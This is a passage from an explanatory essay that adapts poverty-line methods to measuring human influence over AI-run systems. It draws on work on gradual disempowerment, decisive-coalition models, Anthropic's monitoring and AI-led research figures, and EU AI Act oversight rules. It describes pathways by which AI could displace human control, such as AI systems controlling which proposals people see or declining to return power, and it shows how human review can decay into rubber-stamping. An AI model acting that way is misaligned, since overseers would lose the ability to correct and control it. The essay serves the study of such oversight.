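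A further weakness of Ravallion's 2019 version is that, for a given mean income, the line falls as inequality rises, which is when the poor are likely to be falling behind. It falls because the formula multiplies mean income by one minus the Gini coefficient. With a mean of $20 a day, a rise in the Gini from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the line from $10.70 to $7.90.

A higher floor would help, such as the highest value a country's own hybrid line has reached, adjusted for prices. The line could then rise with the median but never fall. In the richest country above, it would stay at $21.15 through the slump, and everyone who had been living on less than $26.44 before the slump would count as poor. The drawback, as Greece's 2008 line showed, is that the peak may have come from an unsustainable boom.

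## How human influence over AI-run systems could be counted

Poverty lines are set in terms of income or consumption, which are measured in money. Human influence over AI-run systems has no such unit, and researchers disagree about what to count. Candidates range from labour's share of national income to the number of planted mistakes that a human reviewer catches.

### Why institutions have served people

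*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want, though far from perfectly. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, but the paper puts more weight on these institutions' dependence on human work and thought.

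In the United States, about 60 percent of national output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of demand. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages, so firms make what workers want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even harmful customs have had a limit, because a custom that ruins its community tends to disappear with it.

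If AI does the work instead of people, institutions no longer depend on people for it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose customers to a faster rival that doesn't, and states face similar pressure from other states. Using one institution to repair another can also move the problem. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they now depend on the government for that income, while the government no longer depends on their taxes.

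The best evidence for this argument is that states that depend on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens. This is suggestive, but Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already was one. The argument also has trouble explaining why many governments treat pensioners well although they no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners vote in countries that still depend on everyone else's work, so we can't infer from their treatment what would happen if hardly anyone worked.

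### Losing a share and losing the basics

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people are well off but hold a shrinking share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. The table gives their examples and the measures they propose.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment | Proposed measures |
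|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live on investments or state payments while AI makes more of the decisions | AI outbids people for land, energy and materials, so necessities become unaffordable | Labour's and AI's shares of output; share of major company decisions made mainly by AI; AI spending without supervision |
| Culture | Human art flourishes but has little effect on the wider culture | People can't understand the culture around them, or it manipulates them | Share of widely seen content made mainly by people; number and depth of relationships with AI |
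| State | People still vote, but politicians rely on AI to write and interpret the law | The state ignores or suppresses its citizens | Complexity of laws; AI's role in courts, policy and security; whether democratic processes still change outcomes |

The first outcome can look like progress. Suppose output is 100 and workers receive 60. If output triples while labour's share halves to 30 percent, workers receive 90. They can buy 50 percent more than before, but their spending directs a much smaller part of the economy. Wages could also be misleading. In a simplified model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages rise as AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

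The second outcome is less clearly defined. It includes people who can't afford food, but Kulveit and colleagues also include people who are fed and housed like farm cattle by an economy they neither understand nor influence. An ordinary poverty rate would count only the first group. A measure of human influence has to track what people can change, separately from what they receive.

Some of the proposed measures track human influence only indirectly. Laws can become more complicated without any AI involvement, because lobbyists ask for exemptions. National accountants would also struggle to separate out AI's share of output, because AI's earnings appear as its owners' income from capital. The last measure in the table is the most direct, since it concerns whether voting or petitioning changes what happens, but Kulveit and colleagues don't explain how to calculate it.

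### Who can decide on a committee of five

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) offers something easier to count. Moon and Boudreaux, of the American research institute RAND, use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions, to study which groups of participants can settle a decision.

*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) defines a coalition as decisive if the whole group ranks one option above another whenever all the coalition's members do. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any member. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

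In a committee of five people who choose between two options by majority vote, any three are decisive. This gives ten minimal coalitions, and each person belongs to six of them. Suppose the committee hands its seats to separate AI systems one at a time.

| Seats held by AI | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
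| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

There are always ten minimal coalitions of three members each, so the change shows only in who belongs to them. The loss is also uneven, since the first AI seat removes six of the ten coalitions in which people could decide by themselves. Once AI systems hold three seats, people need at least one AI vote to decide anything, and the AI systems can decide everything if they agree.

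Moon and Boudreaux call this pathway AI enfranchisement. A second pathway, human disenfranchisement, removes people from the decision. If two of the five leave and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three can decide. Every coalition is still entirely human, but the minimal size has dropped from three to two, so the loss is visible only in the size.

In the third pathway, agenda control, all five people keep their seats, but an AI system chooses which proposals they see. Boudreaux calls this the subtlest of the three in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had left out. If we count only the votes, the result is the same as before. If we count the whole process, a proposal needs the AI to list it and three people to vote for it. There are still ten minimal coalitions, but each now has four members, including the AI.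 The minimal size has gone up even though people have lost influence, so a larger minimal size doesn't always mean more human influence. The result also depends on where the analyst thinks the decision begins.

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) describes the same structure as an oligarchy, because the only groups that can decide are that coalition and any larger group containing it. If the coalition has one member, that member is a dictator. But five people who have to agree unanimously also meet this condition, since the only decisive coalition is all five. Most people wouldn't call that a loss of human control. The end state is worrying only when the coalition consists of AI systems or of very few people.

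The mathematics does not make the end state permanent either, but Boudreaux gives practical reasons why it might be: the AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many connected processes would be expensive. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making, and that governments consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes fields.

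These measures work best where written rules determine who decides. They work less well in a company where a manager formally approves every purchase, and so is a decisive coalition of one on paper, but has accepted the software's suggestion each time for two years.

### What the existing series count

Labour's share of income has the longest record of any candidate measure. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60 percent of American output for over a century, a period that includes electrification, the assembly line and the computer, so a large and lasting fall would be a notable break with the past. But the series measures payment for work, and people can lose control while keeping their pay, or the reverse. For example, labour's share doesn't change if a bank's loan officers keep their salaries while software makes all the loan decisions. It falls if shareholders replace the staff with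 AI, even if those shareholders still decide what the bank does.

The US Census Bureau broadened its survey question on firms' use of AI in November 2025, which broke the series. A firm that would have answered no to the narrower question and yes to the broader one looks like a new user, even if it has changed nothing. A new consumption questionnaire causes the same kind of break in the World Bank's data. Asking the same firms both questions for a while would show how much of a jump came from the wording. Even a consistent series would count a bakery that uses AI to write advertisements the same as a lender that lets AI approve loans.

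The AI company Anthropic publishes a more detailed measure of its own research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of this work that its AI model Claude "leads" rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. The scale comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, which, in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Three of the levels matter most for reading Anthropic's figures:

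| Level | Who does what | Anthropic's research, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 90 percent at this level or above |
| 4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a general instruction, and a person supervises | 26 percent |
| 5, fully autonomous | AI finds the problem, decides what to do, and develops, tests and deploys the solution | None |

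Anthropic's own models produced the ratings from internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. If a later model rates the same records differently, the share could change even if people work the same way. Anthropic could check this by having the old and new models rate the same month's records, and by having people rate a sample.

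The 26 percent is also a share of a total that can grow. Suppose people lead 100 projects, and AI then makes projects cheap enough to start that 35 more begin, all led by AI. AI now leads 35 of 135 projects, or 26 percent, although people still lead the same 100. If AI had instead taken over 26 of the original 100, the share would be the same. Readers can't tell the two cases apart from the index unless Anthropic also publishes how much work people lead.

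METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provided a partial outside check by examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, though this figure is also very uncertain. Staff said that research still advances mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous contributions. This fits a high share at level 3 and none at level 5. It also means that AI can greatly speed up research while people still direct it.

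Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes public evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. A company is a poor sole source for tracking a slow loss of human influence because it can stop publishing a series at any time.

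### Using AI without losing influence

All these series measure either what people earn or how much AI does. *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves open how to tell AI that strengthens people from AI that displaces them, and the forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many proposed measures don't make this distinction. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they haven't necessarily lost anything important, and many would see it as a gain. Boudreaux himself says his agency has grown with AI in many ways, because he can now build applications and simulations he never expected to be able to make.

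The objection is right about most adoption figures. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77 percent of business uses through its programming interface involved handing over tasks, compared with about 50 percent on its chat service. That is more informative than a count of users, but people can hand over a task and keep control of it, as they do when they hire a plumber. *Human empowerment in an AI society*, another forum post, defines disempowerment as the loss of causal influence, by people or the values they endorse, over decisions and the future course of the systems they live in. By that definition, the amount of AI use is at most a reason to check whether such influence has been lost.

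Some adoption figures come with details about where to look for human influence. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the bottleneck in the company's programming. The bottleneck is inconvenient, but it exists because people still check the code. If it disappeared while the amount of code kept growing, someone should find out whether reviewers had gotten better tools or had stopped reading carefully.

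Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The override rate is easy to collect, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many errors the system makes. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions in a year, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers correctly override 80. The next year they override only 8. If the system now makes 10 errors, reviewers still catch 80 percent of them. If it still makes 100, they catch only 8 percent, and their review has little effect.

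*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes separating the two by sending reviewers bad cases on purpose and counting how many they flag. Detecting a gradual loss this way takes a large sample. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 80 percent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Reducing that margin to two points would take more than 1,500 planted errors.

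Anthropic's oversight would be a good place to try counting human influence. Mint reports that the company's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. Business Today gives the flagging rate as one or two per thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million records a week. So about one record in every one to two million reaches a person this way. Researchers also see their own AI agents' work, and the automated monitors may select the right 50, so this fraction doesn't prove that oversight is weak. Planting serious violations among the records would show how many reach a person.

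A reply to the forum post points out that people running such tests tend to plant the kinds of error they already expect, and that an institution may fail to act even when its reviewers notice something, because it fears liability or responds too slowly. The test should therefore continue until somebody corrects the decision, instead of ending when a reviewer reports a problem.

People may also have lost influence if they can't foresee what a system will do. The forum post compares an artist who carries out a particular vision with someone who prompts an image generator repeatedly and picks the best result. A tester could ask people to predict the system's decisions in new cases, but would have to compare their scores with guessing. If the system approves 95 percent of applications, anyone who always guesses "approve" will be right 95 percent of the time.

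Being able to predict a decision is different from being able to influence it, though. A tenant may know exactly which applications a landlord's software will reject and have no way to change that. A patient, by contrast, can't predict most of what a surgeon will do but can refuse the operation.

**Changing the outcome.** The most direct test is to have people ask for something different and see whether they get it. In a simple version, the measure would be

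influence = (chance of an outcome when people ask for it) − (chance of it when they ask for the opposite)

Suppose a bank's directors tell its lending system to expand small-business loans, and it approves 70 percent of applications. When they tell it to cut back, it approves 65 percent. If the applications are otherwise similar, the directors' influence over this outcome is 5 percentage points, however much formal authority they have. Measuring this requires varying the instructions at random across branches or months, because otherwise the effect of a change in the economy could be mistaken for the effect of the instructions.

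The direction of the effect matters as well as its size. The forum post imagines an AI that hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. Pressing the buttons would have enormous effects, but the person couldn't use them to get what they want. People in the test therefore have to state what they intend before they give the instruction.

The count also has to cover requests that matter. A city's traffic system might carry out all of officials' requests for longer green lights but not act on a request to give buses priority over cars. An average over hundreds of small requests would then make the officials appear to be in control. Some important requests, such as switching off the software that runs a power grid, are not safe to try. For those, Moon and Boudreaux's advice to check whether people could take over again suggests a rehearsal in which staff run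 part of the process by hand for a day and record what they can no longer do.

Asking people whether they feel in control takes less effort, and the forum post lists it as a possible sign. The answers have the same weakness as surveys about necessities, because people may get used to having less. Boudreaux warns that losing agency might feel like convenience or relief. In informal polls described in METR's review, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, and METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. People who can misjudge their own speed by that much may also misjudge how much they still decide.

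## Fixed, relative and needs-based lines for human influence

An accurate count of human influence is not enough to determine how little is too little. If people can change 1,800 of an agency's decisions each week, that may be a lot or very little, depending on what the number is compared with. Each type of poverty line uses a different comparison, and an invented example shows how much their results can differ.

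### Ten agencies, five years apart

Suppose ten identical government agencies use AI to decide benefit claims, permits and fines. Each agency makes 1,000 decisions a week, and people can alter 900 of them. Five years later, each makes 20,000 decisions a week, and people can alter 1,800.

| Line | At the start | After five years | Agencies below it after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of alterable decisions | 900 | 900 | 0 |
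| Relative: 60 percent of the current median share | 54% | 5.4% | 0 |
| Anchored: 60 percent of the first year's median share | 54% | 54% | 10 |

No agency starts below any of the lines. Five years later, people can alter twice as many decisions as the fixed line requires, but the share they can alter has fallen from 90 to 9 percent. The relative line has fallen with it, so every agency still passes that line, but all of them fail the anchored one.

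The fixed line correctly shows that people can alter more decisions than before. But the number they can't alter has risen from 100 to 18,200 a week in each agency. The chance that a randomly chosen applicant gets a decision somebody could change has fallen from 90 percent to 9 percent.

The anchored line may be too high, though. To meet it, people would have to be able to alter 10,800 decisions a week in each agency, six times the present number. That makes sense if the extra decisions are refusals of benefits, but there is little point if they are automatic reminders to return a form.

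If people's share falls by the same proportion each year, they keep about 63 percent of the previous year's share.

| Year | Share people can alter | 60% of the current median | 60% of the previous year's median | Anchored line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 54.0% | | 54% |
| 1 | 56.8% | 34.1% | 54.0% | 54% |
| 2 | 35.8% | 21.5% | 34.1% | 54% |
| 3 | 22.6% | 13.6% | 21.5% | 54% |
| 4 | 14.3% | 8.6% | 13.6% | 54% |
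| 5 | 9.0% | 5.4% | 8.6% | 54% |

All ten agencies drop below the anchored line in the second year. If officials move the base year forward every year, as in the fourth column, each agency passes five times in a row, because it keeps 63 percent of the previous year's share and needs only 60. Over those five years, people lose nine tenths of their original share. An anchored line therefore protects against a slow decline only if its base year stays the same.

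### Why the relative line becomes the lenient one

In income statistics, the relative line is usually more demanding than the fixed one. Median income tends to rise over the years, which raises the relative line, while fewer and fewer people fall below the fixed line.

If median influence falls, the relative line falls with it, which hides the loss, and the fixed line becomes the more demanding one. The same has happened with income poverty lines in slumps, such as in Greece after 2008. Slumps usually end, and median income then recovers, but a decline in human influence might not end by itself, because people may lose the skills they would need to take decisions back.

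Another reason to expect the swap is that a share can't exceed 100 percent, whereas income has no upper limit. If the median share of decisions that people can alter is 90 percent, it can rise by only 10 points, which would lift the relative line from 54 to 60 percent, but it can fall by 90 points, which would take the line to zero. If measurement starts while people still control most decisions, the relative line will have little room to rise.

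Median influence may not fall. AI could help caseworkers check claims that they used to pass without reading. In that case the relative line would rise a little, and the usual order would return. Nobody can be sure in advance which way the median will move, so it seems unwise to rely on a line that works in only one direction.

A relative line is still useful for finding the agency that lags behind the others. If nine agencies are at 9 percent and the tenth is at 4, only the tenth falls below the line of 5.4 percent, and an inspector with little time should probably start there. The line can't show whether 9 percent is acceptable.

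### Behind other institutions, or behind AI

The word "relative" can mislead. The European poverty line is relative in that it compares people with others in their country. Relative disempowerment, in which people live well but hold a shrinking share of influence, compares people with AI. A relative line would therefore be the wrong choice for tracking relative disempowerment, because it would compare people's influence only with that of other people.

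The share of decisions that people can alter compares people with AI, but a line at 60 percent of the median share compares agencies only with each other. If AI takes over decisions everywhere at the same rate, each agency's share and the line shrink by the same factor, so no additional agency falls below it. Similarly, a relative poverty rate doesn't change when everybody loses a fifth of their income.

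An authority needs a line that holds the share constant, as the anchored line does, to detect a loss of human influence to AI, and a second line that follows the median to detect an agency that has handed over more than its neighbours. It should label the lines by what they compare, because "relative influence" could refer to either.

### A budget of powers

A needs budget would start from what people must be able to do, which avoids the choice between counts and shares. For a public agency, people might need to be able to stop the system, inspect its decisions, reverse the wrong ones, hear appeals, and run the service without AI. These abilities would mostly require staff time. The agencies and the assumptions in this table are invented.

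| Power | Assumption | Hours a week at the start | Hours a week after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | Drills that average one hour a week | 1 | 1 |
| Inspect | 100 random decisions, 15 minutes each | 25 | 25 |
| Hear appeals | 2 percent of decisions, one hour each | 20 | 400 |
| Reverse | Half of the appeals succeed, 30 minutes each | 5 | 100 |
| Run without AI | Trained staff for the most urgent 5 percent, 30 minutes each | 25 | 500 |
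| Total | | 76 | 1,026 |

Reviewing appeals takes 20 hours a week at first, which is half of a full-time job. Five years later it takes 400 hours, or ten full-time jobs, so the same power needs twenty times the staff. An agency that still has only the half-time post will have three minutes for each appeal. Nobody can examine a disputed claim in that time, but the agency can still truthfully report that it has an appeals procedure.

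The total rises from 76 to 1,026 hours, proportionally less than the number of decisions, because drills and inspections stay the same size. The time human control takes per decision falls from 4.6 minutes to 3.1, which weakens the argument that people won't have time to keep control as AI does more. However, a random sample of 100 is much worse at finding a rare fault among 20,000 decisions than among 1,000, even though it estimates the overall error rate about as well. If a fault harms ten people a week, the sample has a 65 percent chance of including at least one of them when there are 1,000 decisions, but only a 5 percent chance when there are 20,000.

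The budget rises here although nobody has asked for more influence. As in Sen's argument about capabilities, people need more resources to be able to do the same things. The budget doesn't depend on what other agencies do, so a general decline can't lower it. An agency that sets aside 200 hours a week passes easily at the start but fails badly five years later.

An agency also can't move hours between tasks as freely as a household can move money between purchases. A household that spends less on clothes can buy more food, but an agency with 1,026 hours of inspectors' time and nobody to hear appeals doesn't have all the powers on the list. It has to meet the requirement for each power separately, just as a household has to clear both thresholds in Atkinson and Bourguignon's poverty line.

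Both the list and the assumptions need checking as the system changes. If the AI makes better decisions, appeals might fall to half a percent, which would take 100 hours instead of 400. But they might also fall because applicants have given up. If AI prepares a summary of each case, a person may be able to decide an appeal in half the time, which would meet the same need in fewer hours. If AI decides the appeals as well, the hours drop to nearly zero, but people have lost the power to decide them.

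Appeals are worth keeping even when staff can already stop and reverse the system, because without them the budget would protect only the influence of the staff. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that work on human oversight usually concentrates on the operator, such as the judge or caseworker, but that the person subject to the decision also needs room to understand and question it.

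### A hybrid with a floor

A hybrid line could follow the median while it is high and stop following it when it gets too low. For example, the line could be the larger of 20 percent and 60 percent of the current median share:

line = max(20%, 0.6 × median share)

In the yearly table, this line falls with the median until the second year and stays at 20 percent from the third. All ten agencies drop below it in the fourth year, when people can alter 14.3 percent of decisions. They all drop below the anchored line two years earlier, when the share is still 35.8 percent.

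Ravallion and Chen's design, which adds a constant to the moving part, behaves similarly. If the line is *a* + *km* and all agencies have the same share *m*, they fall below it when

*m* < *a* + *km*, or *m* < *a*/(1 − *k*)

With *a* at 18 percent and *k* at 0.4, the line starts at 54 percent, and all ten agencies fall below it once their share is less than 30 percent. If *a* is zero, they never fall below it. So when every agency's share declines equally, only the constant *a* can trigger a warning. The relative part of the line is useful for finding agencies that lag behind while most are doing well.

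The World Bank fits its societal line to the poverty lines that governments already use, but governments have no comparable lines for human influence, so the budget of powers is a better starting point for setting a floor. If officials found that 20 percent of an agency's decisions could seriously harm somebody, they could require that people be able to alter every one of them. Requiring that people be able to alter 20 percent of all decisions would be a poor substitute, because an agency could comply by letting people alter the reminders and leaving the refusals to the AI.

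### What would a price index for influence be?

Everything so far has treated all decisions as equal. But unlike money, influence has no common unit, and no price index to show how a unit's value changes from year to year.

For the ten agencies, how much influence people have lost depends on what each recorded decision represents. Suppose the agencies handle the same 1,000 claims a week throughout, but the new software splits each claim into 20 steps and records each step as a decision. In 900 of the claims, people can alter two steps, including the final one. They can therefore alter only 1,800 of 20,000 decisions, or 9 percent, but they can still change the result of 90 percent of claims, so they have lost little or nothing. If each decision is instead a whole claim, the agencies now handle 20,000 claims a week and people can alter only 1,800 of them, which is a very large loss.

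Weighting decisions by the money or the number of people involved would help, but it raises the question of whether a large building permit matters more than a small disability payment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale from 0 (no meaningful human agency) to 1 (strong influence) and acknowledges that the value depends on the chosen assessment.

A formal model suggests that this problem can't be removed entirely. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models a person who receives advice from an AI system that can't act on its own. The person's power is what they can guarantee for themselves whatever the AI advises. One situation gives at least as much power as another if the person could do at least as well in it for every possible aim. Many pairs of situations can't be ranked this way. Someone rich but housebound and someone poor but mobile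 each have options the other lacks, so ranking them requires a judgement about which aims matter.

If an agency dismisses the staff who could run a service by hand and puts nothing in their place, human influence over that service has clearly fallen. If it also sets up an appeals panel, whether influence has risen or fallen depends on how much weight each change gets. Statisticians could publish the clear cases separately, before applying any weights. Decerf and Ferrando did something comparable for poverty when they identified trends that go in the same direction whatever the weights.

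Oberman also defines an index of disempowerment:

loss = (what the person could originally have attained without the AI) − (what they can expect to attain now)

This is an anchored measure, with its baseline set at the person's ability before the AI arrived. Oberman lists as a limitation that this baseline stays fixed while unaided skill fades. But a baseline that followed the person's current skill would have the relative line's weakness. Suppose someone once scored 80 alone, now scores 75 with AI, and would score only 50 alone today. They have lost 5 points against the original baseline, but the AI appears to have given them 25 if the baseline is their present unaided ability. The second figure is useful for deciding whether to switch the AI off tomorrow, but it includes the lost skill as a gain from the AI.

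### Whose influence

A growing economy can lift everybody above a fixed poverty line. Influence over a particular decision is harder to raise for everyone, because one person's power to settle it limits everyone else's. For example, if an appeals officer can overturn any refusal, a caseworker can no longer make a refusal final.

If AI replaces caseworkers who used to bend the rules in hard cases, and it follows the agency director's instructions exactly, the director gains influence, the caseworkers lose theirs, and applicants can no longer persuade anyone at the counter. Yet a count of decisions that "people" can alter might not change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that a single score for human agency does not show how influence is distributed. An authority should therefore report separately which decisions elected officials, staff and the people affected can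 each change.

People who lose influence over an AI system may get better results in return. Oberman's index includes a credit for a benevolent adviser. For example, a driver who follows good directions arrives sooner, although after a year she may be unable to find the route alone. People can therefore fall below an influence line without being worse off in other ways, so good results don't show that they have kept their influence.

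### When the required human becomes a formality

The most serious weakness of any line based on decisions people *can* alter is that people may not actually use that power. Suppose that the law requires a person to approve every decision, and that each agency employs ten reviewers who together work 400 hours a week. At the start they have 24 minutes for each decision, but five years later they have only 72 seconds. People take part in 100 percent of decisions in both years, so a line based on participation would show no loss.

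*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that this kind of approval "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". It describes an experiment in which a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened racial disparities, because participants anchored on the score. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites the researcher Ben Green's argument that human-oversight policies for government algorithms are rubber stamps in practice.

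Experience may make this worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising an automated system erodes the abilities that supervision requires, so people are least prepared for the rare events in which they are most needed. Oberman's model gives a simple version of how reliance could build up. If ε is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice, then

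next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how strongly each message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. With invented values of 0.05 for η and 0.02 for δ, a person who begins with no reliance follows the advice 37 percent of the time after ten rounds, and eventually 71 percent. They are formally free to ignore it throughout. Oberman calls the equation a caricature, but it shows why a test on the day of deployment isn't enough, since it would have found no reliance at all.

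The evidence on real officials is less one-sided. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews studies of judges who receive algorithmic risk assessments and finds that the scores have at most a very modest effect. The available studies do not show over-reliance, and one by Stevenson and Doleac found that the effect of the recommendations shrank over time. The review also calls for more long-term studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too much, in AI-assisted work such as medical diagnosis, but notes that it seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

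These findings are compatible because a judge usually considers one defendant at a time and answers for the decision by name, while a reviewer with 72 seconds per claim does neither. Tracking human influence therefore means testing whether the required humans affect decisions, rather than assuming that all or none of them do.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends limiting reviewers' workload, asking them to give reasons when they agree with the AI as well as when they disagree, and auditing a sample of their agreements. Reviewers can also reach their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Boudreaux told RAND that he writes down his own ideas before he asks a model. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing people to decide first reduced over-reliance, but that people preferred and trusted designs that didn't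 force them. Agencies that choose software by staff satisfaction may therefore end up with less human influence.

### Participation thresholds

Moon and Boudreaux propose that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement settles a decision. They name democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure as fields for such minimums. They don't suggest a number, but say each minimum should reflect what its field requires for legitimacy and for reversing course.

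This floor has two advantages over one set as a share of all decisions. It concerns who can settle a matter, so an agency can't meet it by letting people alter thousands of reminders. It also doesn't change when other institutions hand more decisions to AI.

But "presence" could mean either the power to block a decision or the power to make one. Suppose a committee of five needs four votes to decide anything. If AI systems hold three seats, every decisive coalition includes at least one of the two people. The two people can block any decision by voting together, but they can't make one by themselves. If the threshold required people to be able to decide alone, AI systems could hold only one seat. A power to block may be enough for launching a weapon, but it clearly isn't for restoring a failed electricity grid, because blocking the AI would leave the grid down.

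People who approve everything, or who see only the options an AI system has selected, can also meet either kind of threshold. Without an audit, the ten agencies with their 72-second reviewers would pass. Boudreaux says RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess what new models do to human decision-making. An audit that planted errors and followed them until somebody corrected the decision would make the threshold much more meaningful.

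Like a poverty rate, any floor also shows only whether the line has been crossed. An agency could fall from 90 percent to 21 percent without breaching a 20 percent floor, and managers might even read the floor as permission to let that happen. Publishing the distance from the line would help. After five years, the ten agencies' share of 9 percent is 55 percent short of a 20 percent floor and 83 percent short of the anchored line.

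### Article 14 as a floor

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already sets a kind of floor by requiring the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, halt the system safely, and stay aware of automation bias.

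This is closest to a needs budget, since it lists powers instead of setting a share. It covers stopping, inspecting and reversing, but not hearing appeals or keeping staff who could run the service without AI. The right to decide not to use a system in a particular case is little use to an agency that has nobody left to do the work.

Article 14 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". In principle, this standard gets stricter as AI does more, whereas a relative line would loosen. In practice, the text doesn't specify how much oversight is commensurate, and the system's provider identifies the measures. The only number it sets is for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Even this rule doesn't apply in policing,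 migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although mistakes in those fields can lead to people being wrongly detained.

The duty is not yet in force for high-risk systems. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* recounts, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it:

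| Systems | Start date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and access to public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems in use before the relevant start date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. According to the regulation, the delay is mainly due to late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities.

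If the invented agencies had started in 2026, their existing systems might not have to comply until the fourth year, when people could alter only about 14 percent of decisions. Even then, compliance might not reveal the loss, because an agency could have a working stop button, clear logs and an override function in every year of the table. Article 14 is useful because it guarantees those tools, and people can't keep any influence without them. But it doesn't require a numerical measure of whether an agency has enough people with enough time to use them.

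### How to change the line later

Any line for human influence will need revising as the systems and the records change. Poverty statistics suggest that each revision should come with a stated reason and past figures recalculated using the new line. The old series should also continue, and someone other than the party being measured should decide on the change.

Suppose that in the third year, when people can alter 22.6 percent of decisions, an official body lowers the anchored line from 54 to 20 percent. The number of agencies below the line falls from ten to none, although nothing in the agencies has changed. The body should call this a change of standard. Correcting the count because better logs showed that it had missed some decisions people could alter would be a remeasurement. Raising the hours in the budget of powers because each appeal now takes longer would be the equivalent of repricing.

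Separating the reasons for a change takes some work because several things often change together, as Our World in Data notes of the World Bank's 2025 revision. The World Bank's *PIP data update on June 5, 2025* (2025) therefore documents the data changes and the reasons for them. Readers need this documentation in cases like Pakistan's, where the poverty figures changed although they still came from the 2018–19 household survey. The Associated Press of Pakistan published an explanation that attributed the new figures to updated thresholds and better data from other countries, not to a fall in living standards.

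Recomputing earlier years with the new line would stop the invented agencies from appearing to recover. None of them was below a 20 percent line in any of the first three years, so the new series shows no improvement in the third year. The World Bank recomputes its past figures at each revision, and reports that the 2025 revision changed the levels but left the trends similar.

The old series would show that all ten agencies have been below 54 percent since the second year. The World Bank still publishes estimates based on the 2017 price data and also lets users set their own poverty line. An authority could let users do the same for influence by publishing each agency's figures instead of only the number that pass. This requires the original records, and the figures can't be recomputed if agencies delete their decision logs after a year.

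Poverty statistics offer a weaker model for the last part of the rule. The British department that changed the base year of its absolute poverty measure is part of the government whose record the measure tracks, and the World Bank revised its poverty line against the advice of its own commission. Both published their methods, which lets outsiders check the result but doesn't give them a say in it.

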